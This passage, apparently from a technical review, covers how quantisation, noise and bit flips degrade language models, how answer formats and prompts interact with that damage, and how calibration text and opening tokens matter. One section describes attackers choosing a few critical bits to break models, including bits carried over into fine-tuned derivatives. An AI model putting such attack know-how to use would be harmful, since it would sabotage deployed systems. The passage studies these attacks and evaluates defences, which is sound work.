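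DeepSeek-R1 was tested on harder reasoning and programming tasks than the other three models. Its score on a set of maths problems fell from 97.6% to 4.0%, although its perplexity rose by only about half. A reasoning model has to continue from its own mistakes for thousands of tokens, and perplexity doesn't measure how well it does this.

### Why rounding and noise usually spare them

Four-bit rounding changes nearly every weight but does little harm, even though a model can depend heavily on a single weight. This is probably because a super weight is much larger than the weights around it. In OLMo-1B, the super weights that Subramanian and colleagues tracked were on average 58 times as large as their neighbours.

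The critical weight is the largest in its group, so it sets the scale for INT4 rounding and keeps almost exactly its original value. A neighbour 58 times smaller is only 0.12 of a rounding step and becomes zero. AWQ further protects Llama-7B's critical weight, known as its super weight, by multiplying it by 12 before rounding.

Gaussian noise also barely changes a super weight. If the noise is 9.5% of the size of a typical neighbouring weight, the super weight changes by less than 0.2%.

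Zeroing weights at random is more dangerous, because large weights are as likely to be zeroed as small ones. At the highest dose Wang and Bagci used, any particular super weight has a 24% chance of being zeroed. This could be one reason two random draws of the same damage sometimes gave quite different results.

Massive activations cause more trouble when quantisation rounds activations as well as weights, because one huge value makes the rounding steps coarser for all the others. With both at eight bits, OLMo-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 7.51 to 8.70. When Yu and colleagues kept the massive activation out of the rounding and restored it afterwards, perplexity was 7.80.

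### What random bit flips do

A bit flip can change any weight by much more than rounding does. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested random flips on OPT-125M, a small model, with its weights stored as eight-bit integers. In each of 500 trials, every bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed close to its normal value of about 25 in most trials, but exceeded 100 in 26 and reached 6,442 in the worst.

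They then ran 1,000 trials at the same rate on each of four larger models, again counting a perplexity above 100 as a failure:

| Model | Average flips per trial | Failures in 1,000 trials | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

Abilities can therefore decline gradually in typical trials even though a few trials break the model. The failure rate and the worst result are more informative than the average, which a single trial can distort. In Qwen2.5-7B, the worst of the 1,000 trials alone adds about 32 to the average perplexity, while the undamaged model's perplexity is about 6.

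Size doesn't explain the differences either. The two 7B models suffered almost the same number of flips, but one failed 34 times as often.

Liu and Chen traced some failures to individual bits and confirmed three of them by flipping that bit alone:

| Model | Location of the weight | Largest signal it multiplies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Feed-forward part, third block | 7.8 | 25 → 2,480 |
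| Llama-2-7B | Attention part, second block | 9.4 | 5.2 → 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Feed-forward part, second block | 141 | 6.1 → 428,000 |

All three confirmed critical bits are in early blocks, in matrices that read from the hidden state. They therefore differ from super weights, which are in down_proj and whose removal damages the model. Three cases are too few to show where most critical bits are.

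In each case the flip hit the sign bit of an eight-bit integer, which moves the weight by 128 steps, whereas rounding moves it by at most half a step. The weight also multiplied one of the two largest signals entering its matrix. If a step is 0.001, the flip changes the weight by 0.128, which makes the output wrong by 0.026 for a signal of 0.2 and by 18 for a signal of 141.

The effect of a bit flip may also depend on when it happens. By the time a model is halfway through a reply, the program has already processed the prompt and cached the first token's results. If a flip then ruins a super weight, the current reply should keep its attention sink, but the next prompt would be processed without one. The damaged weight's other effects would begin immediately.

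### The chance of hitting a critical bit

Suppose c of a model's N bits are critical, meaning that flipping any one of them breaks the model. The chance that k random flips hit at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − c/N)^k ≈ 1 − exp(−ck/N)

Liu and Chen's trials allow a rough estimate of c. If every bit flips with probability 0.0003, a trial misses all the critical bits with probability 0.9997^c. Qwen2.5-7B survived 96.6% of its trials, which gives a c of about 115, out of roughly 52 billion bits:

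| Random flips | Chance of hitting one particular bit | Chance of hitting any of 115 critical bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 52 billion | 1 in 450 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 52 million | 1 in 450,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 52,000 | 0.22% |
| 15.7 million | 0.03% | 3.4% |
| 100 million | 0.19% | 20% |

The same calculation gives about three critical bits for Llama-2-7B, though one failure in 1,000 trials is a very weak basis for an estimate. The true numbers may be lower for both models, because some failures may have needed several flips together.

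These odds apply only to weights stored as integers. An eight-bit integer model can survive millions of random bit flips, but ten may break a BF16 model, because one bit in sixteen is the highest exponent bit, which can make a weight enormous. If every flip of that bit broke the model, the chance of failure after k random flips would be 1 − (15/16)^k, or 6% after one flip and 48% after ten. The real figures are somewhat lower, since a flip in the embedding of a token that doesn't appear in the text has no effect.

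The scales of a quantised model are another weak point. Liu and Chen left them out of their trials, along with the embeddings, the normalisation weights and the output head, which may help explain why *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more pessimistic result than theirs. After 5,000 flips, accuracy fell to 0.048 in a 1.5-billion-weight model, 0.153 in a 7-billion-weight model and 0.584 in a 70-billion-weight model. The 7-billion-weight model scored 0.407 after 500 flips.

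Random flips in integer weights are very unlikely to have caused this result, since Qwen2.5-0.5B survived about 859,000 of them in 998 of 1,000 trials. Yan and colleagues used GGUF files, which usually also contain floating-point scales, and random flips in those scales could explain the result. In the Q4_0 format, for example, each block of 32 weights takes up 144 bits, one of which is the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit scale. About 35 of 5,000 random flips would hit such a bit, and each could multiply 32 weights by 65,536. Deliberately chosen flips would also explain the result.

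The advantage of larger models is plausible, because 5,000 flips affect a smaller share of a larger file. But the figures need independent confirmation, because elsewhere the paper's text reports a result for the output layer that the accompanying table gives for the feed-forward layers.

### Deliberately chosen bits

An attacker who knows a model's weights can search for critical bits instead of waiting for a random fault to hit one, so the odds above no longer apply. In Liu and Chen's tests, 2 to 18 chosen bit flips were enough to push perplexity above 100 in all eight models.

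Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, studied chosen bits one at a time. Five existing selection methods each supplied 64 bits per model, and the researchers restored the original weights before every new flip. They stored the affected matrix as eight-bit integers and left out the embeddings and the output head. The last column of the table counts the flips after which more than half of 1,140 multiple-choice questions got the same first token as an answer:

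| Model | Perplexity below 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Above 1,000 | One answer dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 244 | 7 | 69 | 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 316 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 212 | 50 | 58 | 56 |

Most of the chosen bits did little harm on their own, partly because the selection methods look for sets of bits that do damage together. One method found 61 of the 69 worst flips in Llama-2-7B and 48 of the 58 in Mistral-7B, but none in Gemma-2-2B. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that Gemma may have less extreme signals, which would fit Liu and Chen's explanation.

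The accuracy results make Llama-2-7B look more robust than it is. With the most damaging method, 62 of 64 flips cut Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half, compared with one of 64 for Llama-2-7B. But the undamaged Llama-2-7B scores only 47.1%, so it could fall to random guessing among four options (25%) and lose only 47% of its accuracy, which is below the 50% threshold. Mistral-7B starts at 64.1% and would lose 61%.

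Checking how often a model repeats one answer can reveal damage that its accuracy doesn't show. The most common answers after a flip included a line break, an empty string and the letter "A". With one selection method, at least 14 of 64 flips left Llama-2-7B giving the same answer to more than half of the questions, although its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. The flips may not have caused all of this repetition, because an undamaged model can also favour "A". Wang and colleagues give no comparable figure for the original model.

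Critical positions also tend to survive further training. Wang and colleagues flipped the same bits in models that others had built from these three by adding image input. All 64 bits from the most damaging method reduced the accuracy of the Llama-based versions by at least half. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates before and after a model was trained for conversation. Someone who studies a public model can therefore learn where private models built from it are weak.

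### Rotation as a defence

Liu and Chen's defence removes the alignment between one weight and one very large signal. A rotation matrix Q mixes the entries of a vector without changing its length. If the program multiplies the signals x by Q and the weight matrix W by the reverse rotation, the result stays the same:

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

Suppose two signals are 10 and 0, and their weights are 0.3 and 0.1. The output is 10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1 = 3. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees turns the signals into 7.07 and 7.07 and the weights into 0.141 and 0.283, but the output is still 3. If a bit flip adds 0.5 to the first stored weight, the output is wrong by 5 without the rotation and by 3.5 with it.

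Rotation replaces a few highly sensitive positions with many mildly sensitive ones, and the benefit grows with the number of entries. A signal of 10 spread over 4,096 entries contributes 10/√4096, or about 0.16, to each, so the same flip causes an error of about 0.08.

Rotating the weight matrix should also make super weights less fragile, because it spreads a super weight's value over many stored weights, and losing one stored weight removes only a small part of that value.

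To save computation, Liu and Chen rotate the entries with the largest signals most thoroughly. With this method, none of the four models failed in 1,000 random trials, and Qwen2.5-7B's worst perplexity fell from 32,500 to 8.4. The other three models went from one or two failures to none, which is weak evidence by itself, but their worst results also clearly improved. Llama-2-7B's fell from 934 to 6.4.

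A general-purpose rotation, designed to improve quantisation, did just as well against random flips. The specialised version mainly helped small models against chosen ones:

| Model | Chosen flips before perplexity exceeds 100, general rotation | Specialised rotation |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 43 | more than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | 99 |
| Five larger models | more than 100 | more than 100 |

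On an H200 chip, the specialised rotation slowed prompt processing by 5.2 to 14.1% and token generation by 0.5 to 9.8%. It needed less than 0.6% more storage and no retraining. The general rotation slowed prompt processing by 13.9 to 68.2%.

Both rotations also make a known single-bit fault much harder to reproduce. With the specialised version, recreating the three confirmed faults exactly took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes. An attack that works differently might still need fewer changes.

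RADAR, an earlier defence that Liu and Chen included in their comparison, tries to locate faults while the model is running. It keeps a short checksum for each group of 512 weights and switches off any group whose checksum no longer matches. It failed in every random trial. At a flip rate of 0.03%, a group of 512 eight-bit weights contains 1.2 flips on average, so about 71% of groups are damaged, and switching off so many destroys the model. At realistic fault rates it would switch off very few groups, but checking the checksums more than doubled the time per generated token in the two largest models tested.

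Keeping spare copies of the super weights would take fewer resources, since Yu and colleagues found at most six per model. This precaution would protect against the loss of those weights, but not against a bit flip that makes an ordinary weight enormous. The protection from rotation is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover the normalisation weights, the embeddings or the scales.

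## How prompt wording and answer format change the effect of damage

Suppose a tester asks the same questions in two answer formats, before and after rounding a model to four bits:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 80% | 70% |
| Four bits | 78% | 60% |
| Cost of the damage | 2 points | 10 points |

The undamaged model scores 10 points lower in format B than in format A, so the format affects accuracy. It also affects how much the damage reduces accuracy, which statisticians call an interaction. The damage reduces accuracy by 2 points in format A and 10 points in format B, so the interaction is 10 − 2 = 8 points. If the four-bit model had scored 68% in format B, the damage would reduce accuracy by 2 points in both formats and there would be no interaction, even though the undamaged model would still score 10 points lower in format B.

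Measuring an interaction takes all four scores. Trying many prompts on a quantised model alone shows only that the model is sensitive to prompts. Measuring the interaction also takes a lot of questions, because each score adds its own sampling error. With 300 separate questions behind each score, the 8-point interaction in this example would have a standard error of about 5 points. Asking the same questions in all four cases usually reduces that error.

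Damage can reduce accuracy more under one format than another even when both start with equal accuracy. If the correct answer to a question has a margin of 2 under one wording and 0.3 under another, the undamaged model gets it right both times. Damage that lowers each margin by 0.5 makes the model wrong only under the second wording.

### Format sensitivity without damage

Undamaged models can be sensitive to format. FormatSpread (2023) tested this by varying only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning.

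Sadrieh tested four undamaged models and found that a single wording was rarely best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual questions came from the particular combination of wording and question. Two wordings can therefore have the same average accuracy but different sets of fragile questions.

It is less clear whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger models and those with supervised fine-tuning were less sensitive. But Sadrieh cites earlier measurements in which the spread of scores across prompts rose slightly from the 7- to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2's chat model. The two results use different measures. Qin and colleagues tracked how strongly the question's words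 and their combinations influence the answer's score, which can change a lot while the answer stays the same. The "interactions" in their title are between words in the input, not between format and damage.

### Four ways of giving the same answer

Wang and Bagci measured the interaction with damage directly, by asking their 16 tasks in four answer formats. The table gives the median fragility of each format relative to choosing. The last column uses their formula to show how much above-chance ability would remain under random damage that leaves 90% of it when choosing:

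| Format | What the model does | Fragility, random damage | Fragility, compression | Ability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Writes nothing; a program compares the probabilities of the candidate answers | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Bare answer | Writes "Paris" | 1.5 | 1.4 | 85% |
| JSON | Writes {"answer": "Paris"} | 2.5 | 2.1 | 77% |
| Twice | Writes "Paris, Paris" | 8 | 6.5 | 43% |

Fragility compares each damaged score with the undamaged score in the same format, so a format doesn't count as fragile just because it was harder to begin with. The order in the table held in 25 of 26 combinations of model and random damage and 19 of 21 combinations of model and compression method.

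Changing the answer format multiplies the fragility of different tasks by roughly the same factor. One factor for the task and one for the format together explain a median of 89% of the variation in fragility, measured on a logarithmic scale. The format matters at least as much as the task. Averaged over all the damaged copies, models kept 42 percentage points more of their ability when choosing an answer than when writing it twice, compared with a 33-point gap between the quarter of tasks with the widest margins and the quarter with the narrowest.

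Choosing should be easier to preserve because the correct answer has to beat only a few listed rivals, not the whole vocabulary.

The gap between choosing and writing a bare answer is the least certain part of this result, because it depends on how the scoring treats guesses. Nine of the 16 tasks ask for an option letter or a yes or no, and Wang and Bagci subtract the chance score even when the model writes its answer. But a badly damaged model may write nonsense, which is never right by chance. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 85% to 55%. The model has kept half of its ability if the chance level is 25%, but 65% if it is zero, which makes its fragility about 1.6 times lower.

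That is as large as the reported difference between the two formats. With the chance level set to zero for all written answers, choosing an answer was more robust to damage than writing a bare answer in only five of the eight models, short of the seven required in advance.

### Right answers in broken templates

In the two formats with a template, a response counts as correct only if both the template and the answer are right. At intermediate damage, 83% of the incorrect responses in the written-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. Damaged models gave the correct bare answer to 69% of the questions they failed in the written-twice format. Of the questions they failed as bare answers, they got only 1 to 4% right in the written-twice format.

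Wang and Bagci also rescored the responses, counting any that contained the correct answer as correct. Fragility relative to choosing fell from 2.5 to 1.64 for JSON and from 8 to 1.93 for writing the answer twice, but hardly changed for bare answers (1.45). This rule is lenient towards written responses, because a wrong response can contain the correct answer. Even so, most of the extra fragility comes from the template.

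The number of tokens doesn't explain why writing an answer twice is so fragile, because the JSON template has more fixed tokens to get right yet is less fragile. Wang and Bagci tried four explanations based on the undamaged model's confidence in what it has to write, and none separated the two formats. The margin of the first answer, for example, was smallest for JSON in all eight models, which wrongly predicts that JSON is the most fragile. Having to repeat the answer may disturb the model's work on the question. In an early trial, an undamaged Mistral-7B got only 25% of two-number additions right when it had to write the answer twice.

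Broken templates matter in practice when another program reads the output. In function calling, a model requests an action by writing the name of a function and its inputs in a fixed format. Wang and Bagci found that 68% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77% of those contained the right function and inputs. A parser that tolerates format errors could recover many of these calls, but it could not correct a wrong function.

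### Comparing benchmarks

When two benchmarks use different answer formats, comparing their drops in accuracy can give a misleading picture of which ability the damage harmed more. Suppose a model scores 80% on both a yes/no test and a free-answer test, and damage lowers the scores to 71% and 64% respectively. The free-answer score falls by more points. But guessing earns 50% on the yes/no test, so the model has lost 9 of its 30 points above chance there, or 30%. On the free-answer test, where guessing earns almost nothing, it has lost 16 of 80, or 20%.

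Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine, the differences between tasks shrank, disappeared or reversed after the two researchers corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. Huang and colleagues, for example, had found that bit flips lowered scores by the most points on programming and on the yes/no test BoolQ. After the correction for chance, models lose 12 to 24% of their above-chance score on two-option tests, but only 3.6% on the maths test GSM8K. Some of the recalculated figures come from published graphs and may be off by up to three points, so the small differences are less reliable than the large reversals.

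The correction doesn't remove every difference. Before it was applied, three-bit quantisation in one set of models seemed to harm written maths answers more than multiple-choice answers to knowledge questions. After correction, the losses are nearly equal for the 7-billion-weight model, at 42% for maths and 38% for knowledge, but the 13-billion-weight model still loses 34% on maths and 17% on knowledge.

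Tasks that require more writing are not always more fragile. Wang and Bagci report that *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found chain-of-thought answers more robust to hardware faults than direct answers to the same questions.

Wang and Bagci recommend comparing abilities within one format, correcting for chance, and counting broken templates separately from wrong answers. This advice also applies to tests of a single quantised model. Kocabay and colleagues' four-bit output head changed 23% of top tokens but barely affected multiple-choice scores. Choosing an answer is the most robust of the four formats, so multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to how well the same model will write JSON or call functions.

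### Rewording prompts for quantised models

The evidence is more mixed on whether rewording a prompt, without changing the required answer, alters the effect of damage.

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, had original and quantised models judge whether statements were true or false. They put one of 18 instructions before each statement, telling the model to be honest, to be neutral or to lie. Instructions to lie often produced false answers at sixteen, four and two bits. The original models were therefore susceptible to misleading prompts too, although the abstract applies the phrase "very susceptible" to the quantised ones. The study found an effect of wording but did not calculate whether quantisation made it larger, a question the paper lists as future work.

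An interaction between the prompt and the damage would also be hard to interpret in this test, because a model that gives false answers when told to lie is following instructions. Damage that made the model worse at following instructions could make it look more truthful.

The effect of quantisation on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, depended on the form of the statement. With the four-bit method AWQ, the model lost 2.2 points on simple statements (from 96.3% to 94.1%) but 18.1 points on pairs of statements joined by "and" (from 91.8% to 73.7%). With GPTQ, also at four bits, it gained 1.5 points on the joined pairs. Judging two statements at once is harder than judging one, so the larger drop with AWQ isn't purely an effect of wording.

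Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, did measure an interaction. They gave 12 models programming problems, then altered the descriptions by capitalising random letters, swapping in synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. Their score is

drop in the original model's accuracy / drop in the quantised model's accuracy

If the alterations lower the original model's result from 60% to 50% and the quantised model's from 58% to 53%, the score is 10/5 = 2. A score above 1 means that the quantised model's result fell by less.

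Across Fang and colleagues' 126 comparisons, the quantised model was more robust in 65 (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), with 7 tied. If neither version had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three. The comparisons aren't independent, because two of the four test sets reuse the problems of the other two with stricter checks. Fang and colleagues give a different figure for the quantised model, 59.72%, in their conclusion.

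This is weak evidence that quantisation generally protects models against altered prompts. Individual models may differ, since the original Llama-3.1-8B was nearly always more robust than its quantised version, while the reverse was usually true for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. But some of the most striking scores rest on very few problems. The HumanEval test set has only 164, so a score of 5 could mean that the original model lost five problems and the quantised model lost one. Fang and colleagues don't state the number of bits for these comparisons, though other passages suggest eight, and eight-bit rounding does little damage.

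They also report that quantised models withstand more random noise in their weights. However, their program added noise only to trainable parameters, and the quantisation library they used normally freezes the quantised weights. The noise may therefore have missed most of the quantised model.

*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) shows the clearest interaction between quantisation and wording. It tested ten small models and five quantised copies of each on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. Each question offers two people or groups and an "Unknown" option. "Unknown" is correct when the text doesn't contain the answer, and choosing it counts as over-abstention when the text does.

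Paxton and colleagues subtracted the original model's rate of biased answers from the quantised model's for each of five prompt wordings. The change had the same direction under all five prompts in only 14 of the 50 quantised copies. For over-abstention, the direction was the same in 13 of 50. If each direction were equally likely by chance, about 3 of the 50 copies would agree across all five prompts, so some of these changes are probably consistent effects of quantisation. In the other copies, wording may reverse the effect, or the true change may be so close to zero that small fluctuations decide its sign. Paxton and colleagues report no test that would distinguish these two explanations.

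SmolLM2-1.7B with eight-bit weights and activations changed by far more than small fluctuations could explain. Its rate of biased answers fell by 3.08 points under one prompt and by 32.12 under another, while over-abstention rose by between 4.13 and 32.34 points. A tester who used only one of these prompts could have concluded either that quantisation barely affected the model or that it changed the model's behaviour drastically. Average accuracy fell only from 43.3% to 42.9%, so it would not have revealed these changes. This copy's activations are also rounded, so the damage may not come from the weights.

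Biased answers became rarer in 26 of the 50 copies, but in 20 of those 26 over-abstention (answering "Unknown" too often) also rose. Paxton and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered with "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models chose between social groups in almost the same pattern at four bits as at full precision, with correlations of 0.975 to 0.992. Quantisation may therefore change how often these models abstain more than it changes which group they pick, although the published check covers only the four-bit copies, not the eight-bit copy with the largest shift.

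## How chat templates and opening tokens change the effect of damage

Unlike rewording a question, applying a chat template changes the first tokens of the input, which often become attention sinks. Errors at those tokens reach every later position. A template can also make a conversation unlike the calibration text used to choose the rounding during quantisation, and it determines which special token the model must produce to stop. Researchers have good evidence about opening tokens and calibration text, but much less about the template itself.

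### Errors that every later token reads

For each token, an attention head caches two vectors, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, the head compares that token's query vector with each cached key to calculate an attention weight, then adds the value, scaled by that weight, to its output. The model computes the opening tokens' keys and values once and reuses them, along with any errors they contain, for the rest of the conversation.

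In the earlier example, a sink with a score of 5 among 20 other tokens with scores of 0 receives 88% of the attention. If an error in its key lowers the score to 4, its share falls to 73%, and the other tokens' combined share more than doubles, from 12% to 27%. Lowering one ordinary token's score by the same amount moves less than half a percent of the attention.

Errors in the sink's value can also do harm. *IntactKV* (Liu, Bai et al., 2024) found that the entries of a sink's value vectors in LLaMA-7B are typically about 0.04 in size, compared with 0.46 for other tokens. This lets a head attend to the sink while adding almost nothing to the hidden state. An error of 0.04 hardly disturbs an ordinary token's value, but it is as large as a typical entry in the sink's value, and the head passes on 88% of the error.

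IntactKV removes these errors by using the original full-precision model to process the opening tokens once and saving their keys and values from every layer. The quantised model then loads this cache instead of computing its own, and processes the rest of the input as usual. The full-precision model is no longer needed once the cache is saved.

The saved tokens must form an unbroken run from the start of the input, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. For base models, Liu and colleagues save only the start token, a special token that usually opens the input. For Vicuna, a family of chat models built from LLaMA, they save the whole 34-token system prompt, which consists of the start token, two sentences that describe a helpful assistant, and the marker that opens the user's turn. The cache for these tokens is 0.13% of the size of the 7-billion-weight model.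 But the cache works only for this exact prompt, so an operator who changes an early word needs the full-precision model again to recompute it.

In this prompt, LLaMA-2-7B has a sink at the full stop after the first sentence as well as at the start token, and LLaMA-30B also has one at an apostrophe. The wording of a system prompt can therefore affect which tokens become sinks.

To see which tokens matter, Liu and colleagues rounded four LLaMA models to three bits and gave them 128 conversations that all began with this prompt. They restored the correct cache for more and more of the opening tokens and measured the error on the text after the prompt. The error kept falling, with the largest drops when they restored a sink. Because the weights and the later text stayed the same, this is good evidence that restoring the cache caused the error to fall.

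Restoring the start token alone also improves perplexity. The table gives results on C4 with three-bit weights:

| Model | Full precision | Round-to-nearest | With intact start token | AWQ | With intact start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7.36 | 9.15 | 8.52 | 8.26 | 8.12 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 5.73 | 6.27 | 6.13 | 6.05 | 6.04 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 9.48 | 18.96 | 16.89 | 12.69 | 12.42 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 7.20 | 18.65 | 14.11 | 8.55 | 8.35 |

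In these models, one token's cache accounts for 22 to 40% of the damage under round-to-nearest, but only 3 to 16% under AWQ. Repairing that cache had the most striking effect on LLaMA-3-8B under GPTQ, where perplexity fell from 51.69 to 13.08. LLaMA-3-70B under GPTQ still had a perplexity of about 35,000 after the repair.

Four-bit quantisation does little damage for an intact start token to repair. The 13-billion-weight Vicuna v1.3 averaged 66.84% on seven common-sense tests under round-to-nearest, with or without the intact start token. Under AWQ, the intact token raised the average from 66.80% to 66.89%.

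The system-prompt version is closer to ordinary chat use. GPT-4 scored replies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, out of ten. With three-bit weights, the intact prompt raised the score in five of six comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.38 points, and lowered it by 0.06 in the sixth. The largest gain was for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna quantised with round-to-nearest, which rose from 4.34 to 4.72. The same model scored 5.31 at full precision.

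Liu and colleagues also trained the saved cache on 128 conversations to offset errors in later tokens, which raised most scores slightly further. Training could use any adjustable numbers to compensate for errors elsewhere, so this extra gain doesn't show that the opening tokens were damaged.

None of this shows whether a quantised model loses more performance with a template than without one. Liu and colleagues used the system prompt for MT-Bench but not for multiple-choice tests, because they had noticed that putting questions from the knowledge test MMLU into Vicuna's prompt lowered accuracy. The results support protecting the opening tokens at three bits, whatever those tokens are.

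### Other ways to protect the opening tokens

In *KVQuant*, Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2024) round the key-value cache instead of the weights. They found the model unusually sensitive to errors in the first token, so they kept that token's keys and values in sixteen bits. This improved perplexity, particularly when they stored the rest of the cache at two bits per value.

Storing a sink's cache at four bits seems to do little harm if its contents are correct. In models whose weights and activations were already at four bits, Liu and colleagues rounded their saved cache to four bits too, and perplexity rose by only 0.05 on average. So most of the harm at the opening tokens probably comes from damaged weights that compute the wrong keys and values.

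In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 studies and describe several other approaches. Some keep the sinks' entries when compressing the cache, and others add trained tokens at the start of the input. A newer approach changes the attention calculation, for example by adding gates that depend on the input. These gates weaken the sinks and reduce the damage from quantisation, so IntactKV's gains may be smaller in models with such gates.

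### Rounding fitted to a different kind of text

GPTQ's rounding suits its calibration text and can backfire on other text. In the earlier example, it stored the weights 0.014 and 0.024 as 0.01 and 0.03 because their inputs had a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that this correlation holds in web text but drops to 0.1 in conversations. The table gives the average squared output error in millionths, for inputs of typical size 1:

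| Correlation between the inputs | Both to nearest | Second weight up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (web text, used for calibration) | 48 | 28 |
| 0.1 (conversations, met in use) | 35 | 47 |

GPTQ's choice cuts the error by 42% on web text but raises it by 34% in conversation.

The choice of calibration text can have a very large effect on reasoning models. Lian and colleagues used GPTQ to quantise Qwen3-4B to three bits with five different calibration texts. With WikiText, average accuracy was 28% and the average chain of thought was 30,000 tokens long. With the model's own solutions to maths problems, accuracy was 65% and the average chain was 12,000 tokens. The BF16 model reached 73% with an average of 8,500 tokens.

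The model's own solutions to programming problems also worked better as calibration text than WikiText, C4 or UltraChat, a collection of instruction dialogues. For a reasoning model, it is therefore not enough for calibration text to resemble a chat.

Lian and colleagues calibrated on the maths solutions in their main experiments too, so the 5.4-point loss they report for the same model under three-bit GPTQ is much smaller than someone who calibrates on WikiText should expect.

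Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Your Own Thoughts*, separated the subject of the text from its author. They reduced each weight of Qwen3-4B to one of three values (about 1.58 bits) and always used 4 million tokens of calibration text. The table gives average accuracy on three maths and two programming tests:

| Calibration text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web text | near zero on most tests |
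| Maths and programming questions with answers | 17.4% |
| Similar questions with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 20.1% |
| Similar questions with Qwen3-4B's own reasoning | 45.6% |
| No quantisation | 73.4% |

Text on the right subject helps, but the model's own reasoning adds another 28 points, while reasoning from a much stronger model adds fewer than three. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a small quantised model can't imitate a far larger one. However, their method matches internal signals rather than training the model to imitate the text. A simpler explanation is that a model's own text produces the internal signals that will occur when it generates text again.

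### When calibration text hardly matters

Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, found much smaller effects on short benchmark tasks. They calibrated six models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights on either general text alone or general text mixed with training questions from several benchmarks. The table shows how much the mixture changed average accuracy on ten tasks, in percentage points. The SignRound V2 method adjusts its rounding over many small steps.

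| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| GPTQ | −0.07 | +0.23 | −0.44 |
| SignRound V2 | +0.01 | +0.36 | +1.83 |

The two-bit results for AWQ and GPTQ mean little, because those models had lost most of their ability with either text. Llama-3.1-70B kept slightly more of its ability under two-bit GPTQ, where the mixture gained 2.33 points.

Three-bit GPTQ gained 0.23 points here but 37 points in Lian and colleagues' experiment. The texts and models differ, but the tasks are probably an important reason. In most of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, the model compares a few listed answers, whereas a reasoning model has to keep its reasoning coherent over thousands of generated tokens. Four-bit quantisation also does less damage, so there is less to recover. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that a reasoning model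 with 1.5 billion weights lost 1.4 points at four bits, but more than 10 at three, even with the better of two methods.

Close decisions can change even when the average stays stable. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, quantised eight models with four-bit GPTQ and varied the share of calibration questions on which the original model had a small margin. A 75% share best preserved the models' decisions about whether a passage contains an answer, while 50% worked better for ordinary multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell below the original's in 76% of cases with WikiText and in 79% with the 50% mixture, so the mixture helped preserve the original model's preferences without producing more correct answers.

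### Subject, layout and template markers

Jiang and colleagues' control tests suggest that the layout of calibration text matters as well as its subject. With SignRound V2 at two bits, five of their models gained 1.60 points from questions with the correct answer marked, 1.44 from questions with a wrong answer marked, and 0.88 from questions with no answer marked. Marking an answer therefore helps whether or not the answer is right. Supplementary questions from two school-science tests improved MMLU scores by 1.50 points more than MMLU's own training questions did.

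These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of a chat template's markers. The marked answers add words as well as layout, and Lian and colleagues don't say whether their calibration texts included the template. A clean test would be to calibrate on the same conversations twice, once with the markers and once without.

Five markers in a sample of 2,048 tokens are only 0.2% of the positions, but GPTQ gives more weight to positions with large inputs. If the first token's input vector to a matrix is 100 times as long as every other token's, it supplies about 83% of the total squared length. This could happen in the early down_proj matrices that create the sinks. Whether each calibration sample begins with the start token might therefore matter more than all the other markers together.

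This might also explain why restoring one token repaired most of the damage GPTQ did to LLaMA-3-8B. If the calibration samples lacked a start token, GPTQ would have fitted those matrices to a different first token. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Tokens that end a turn

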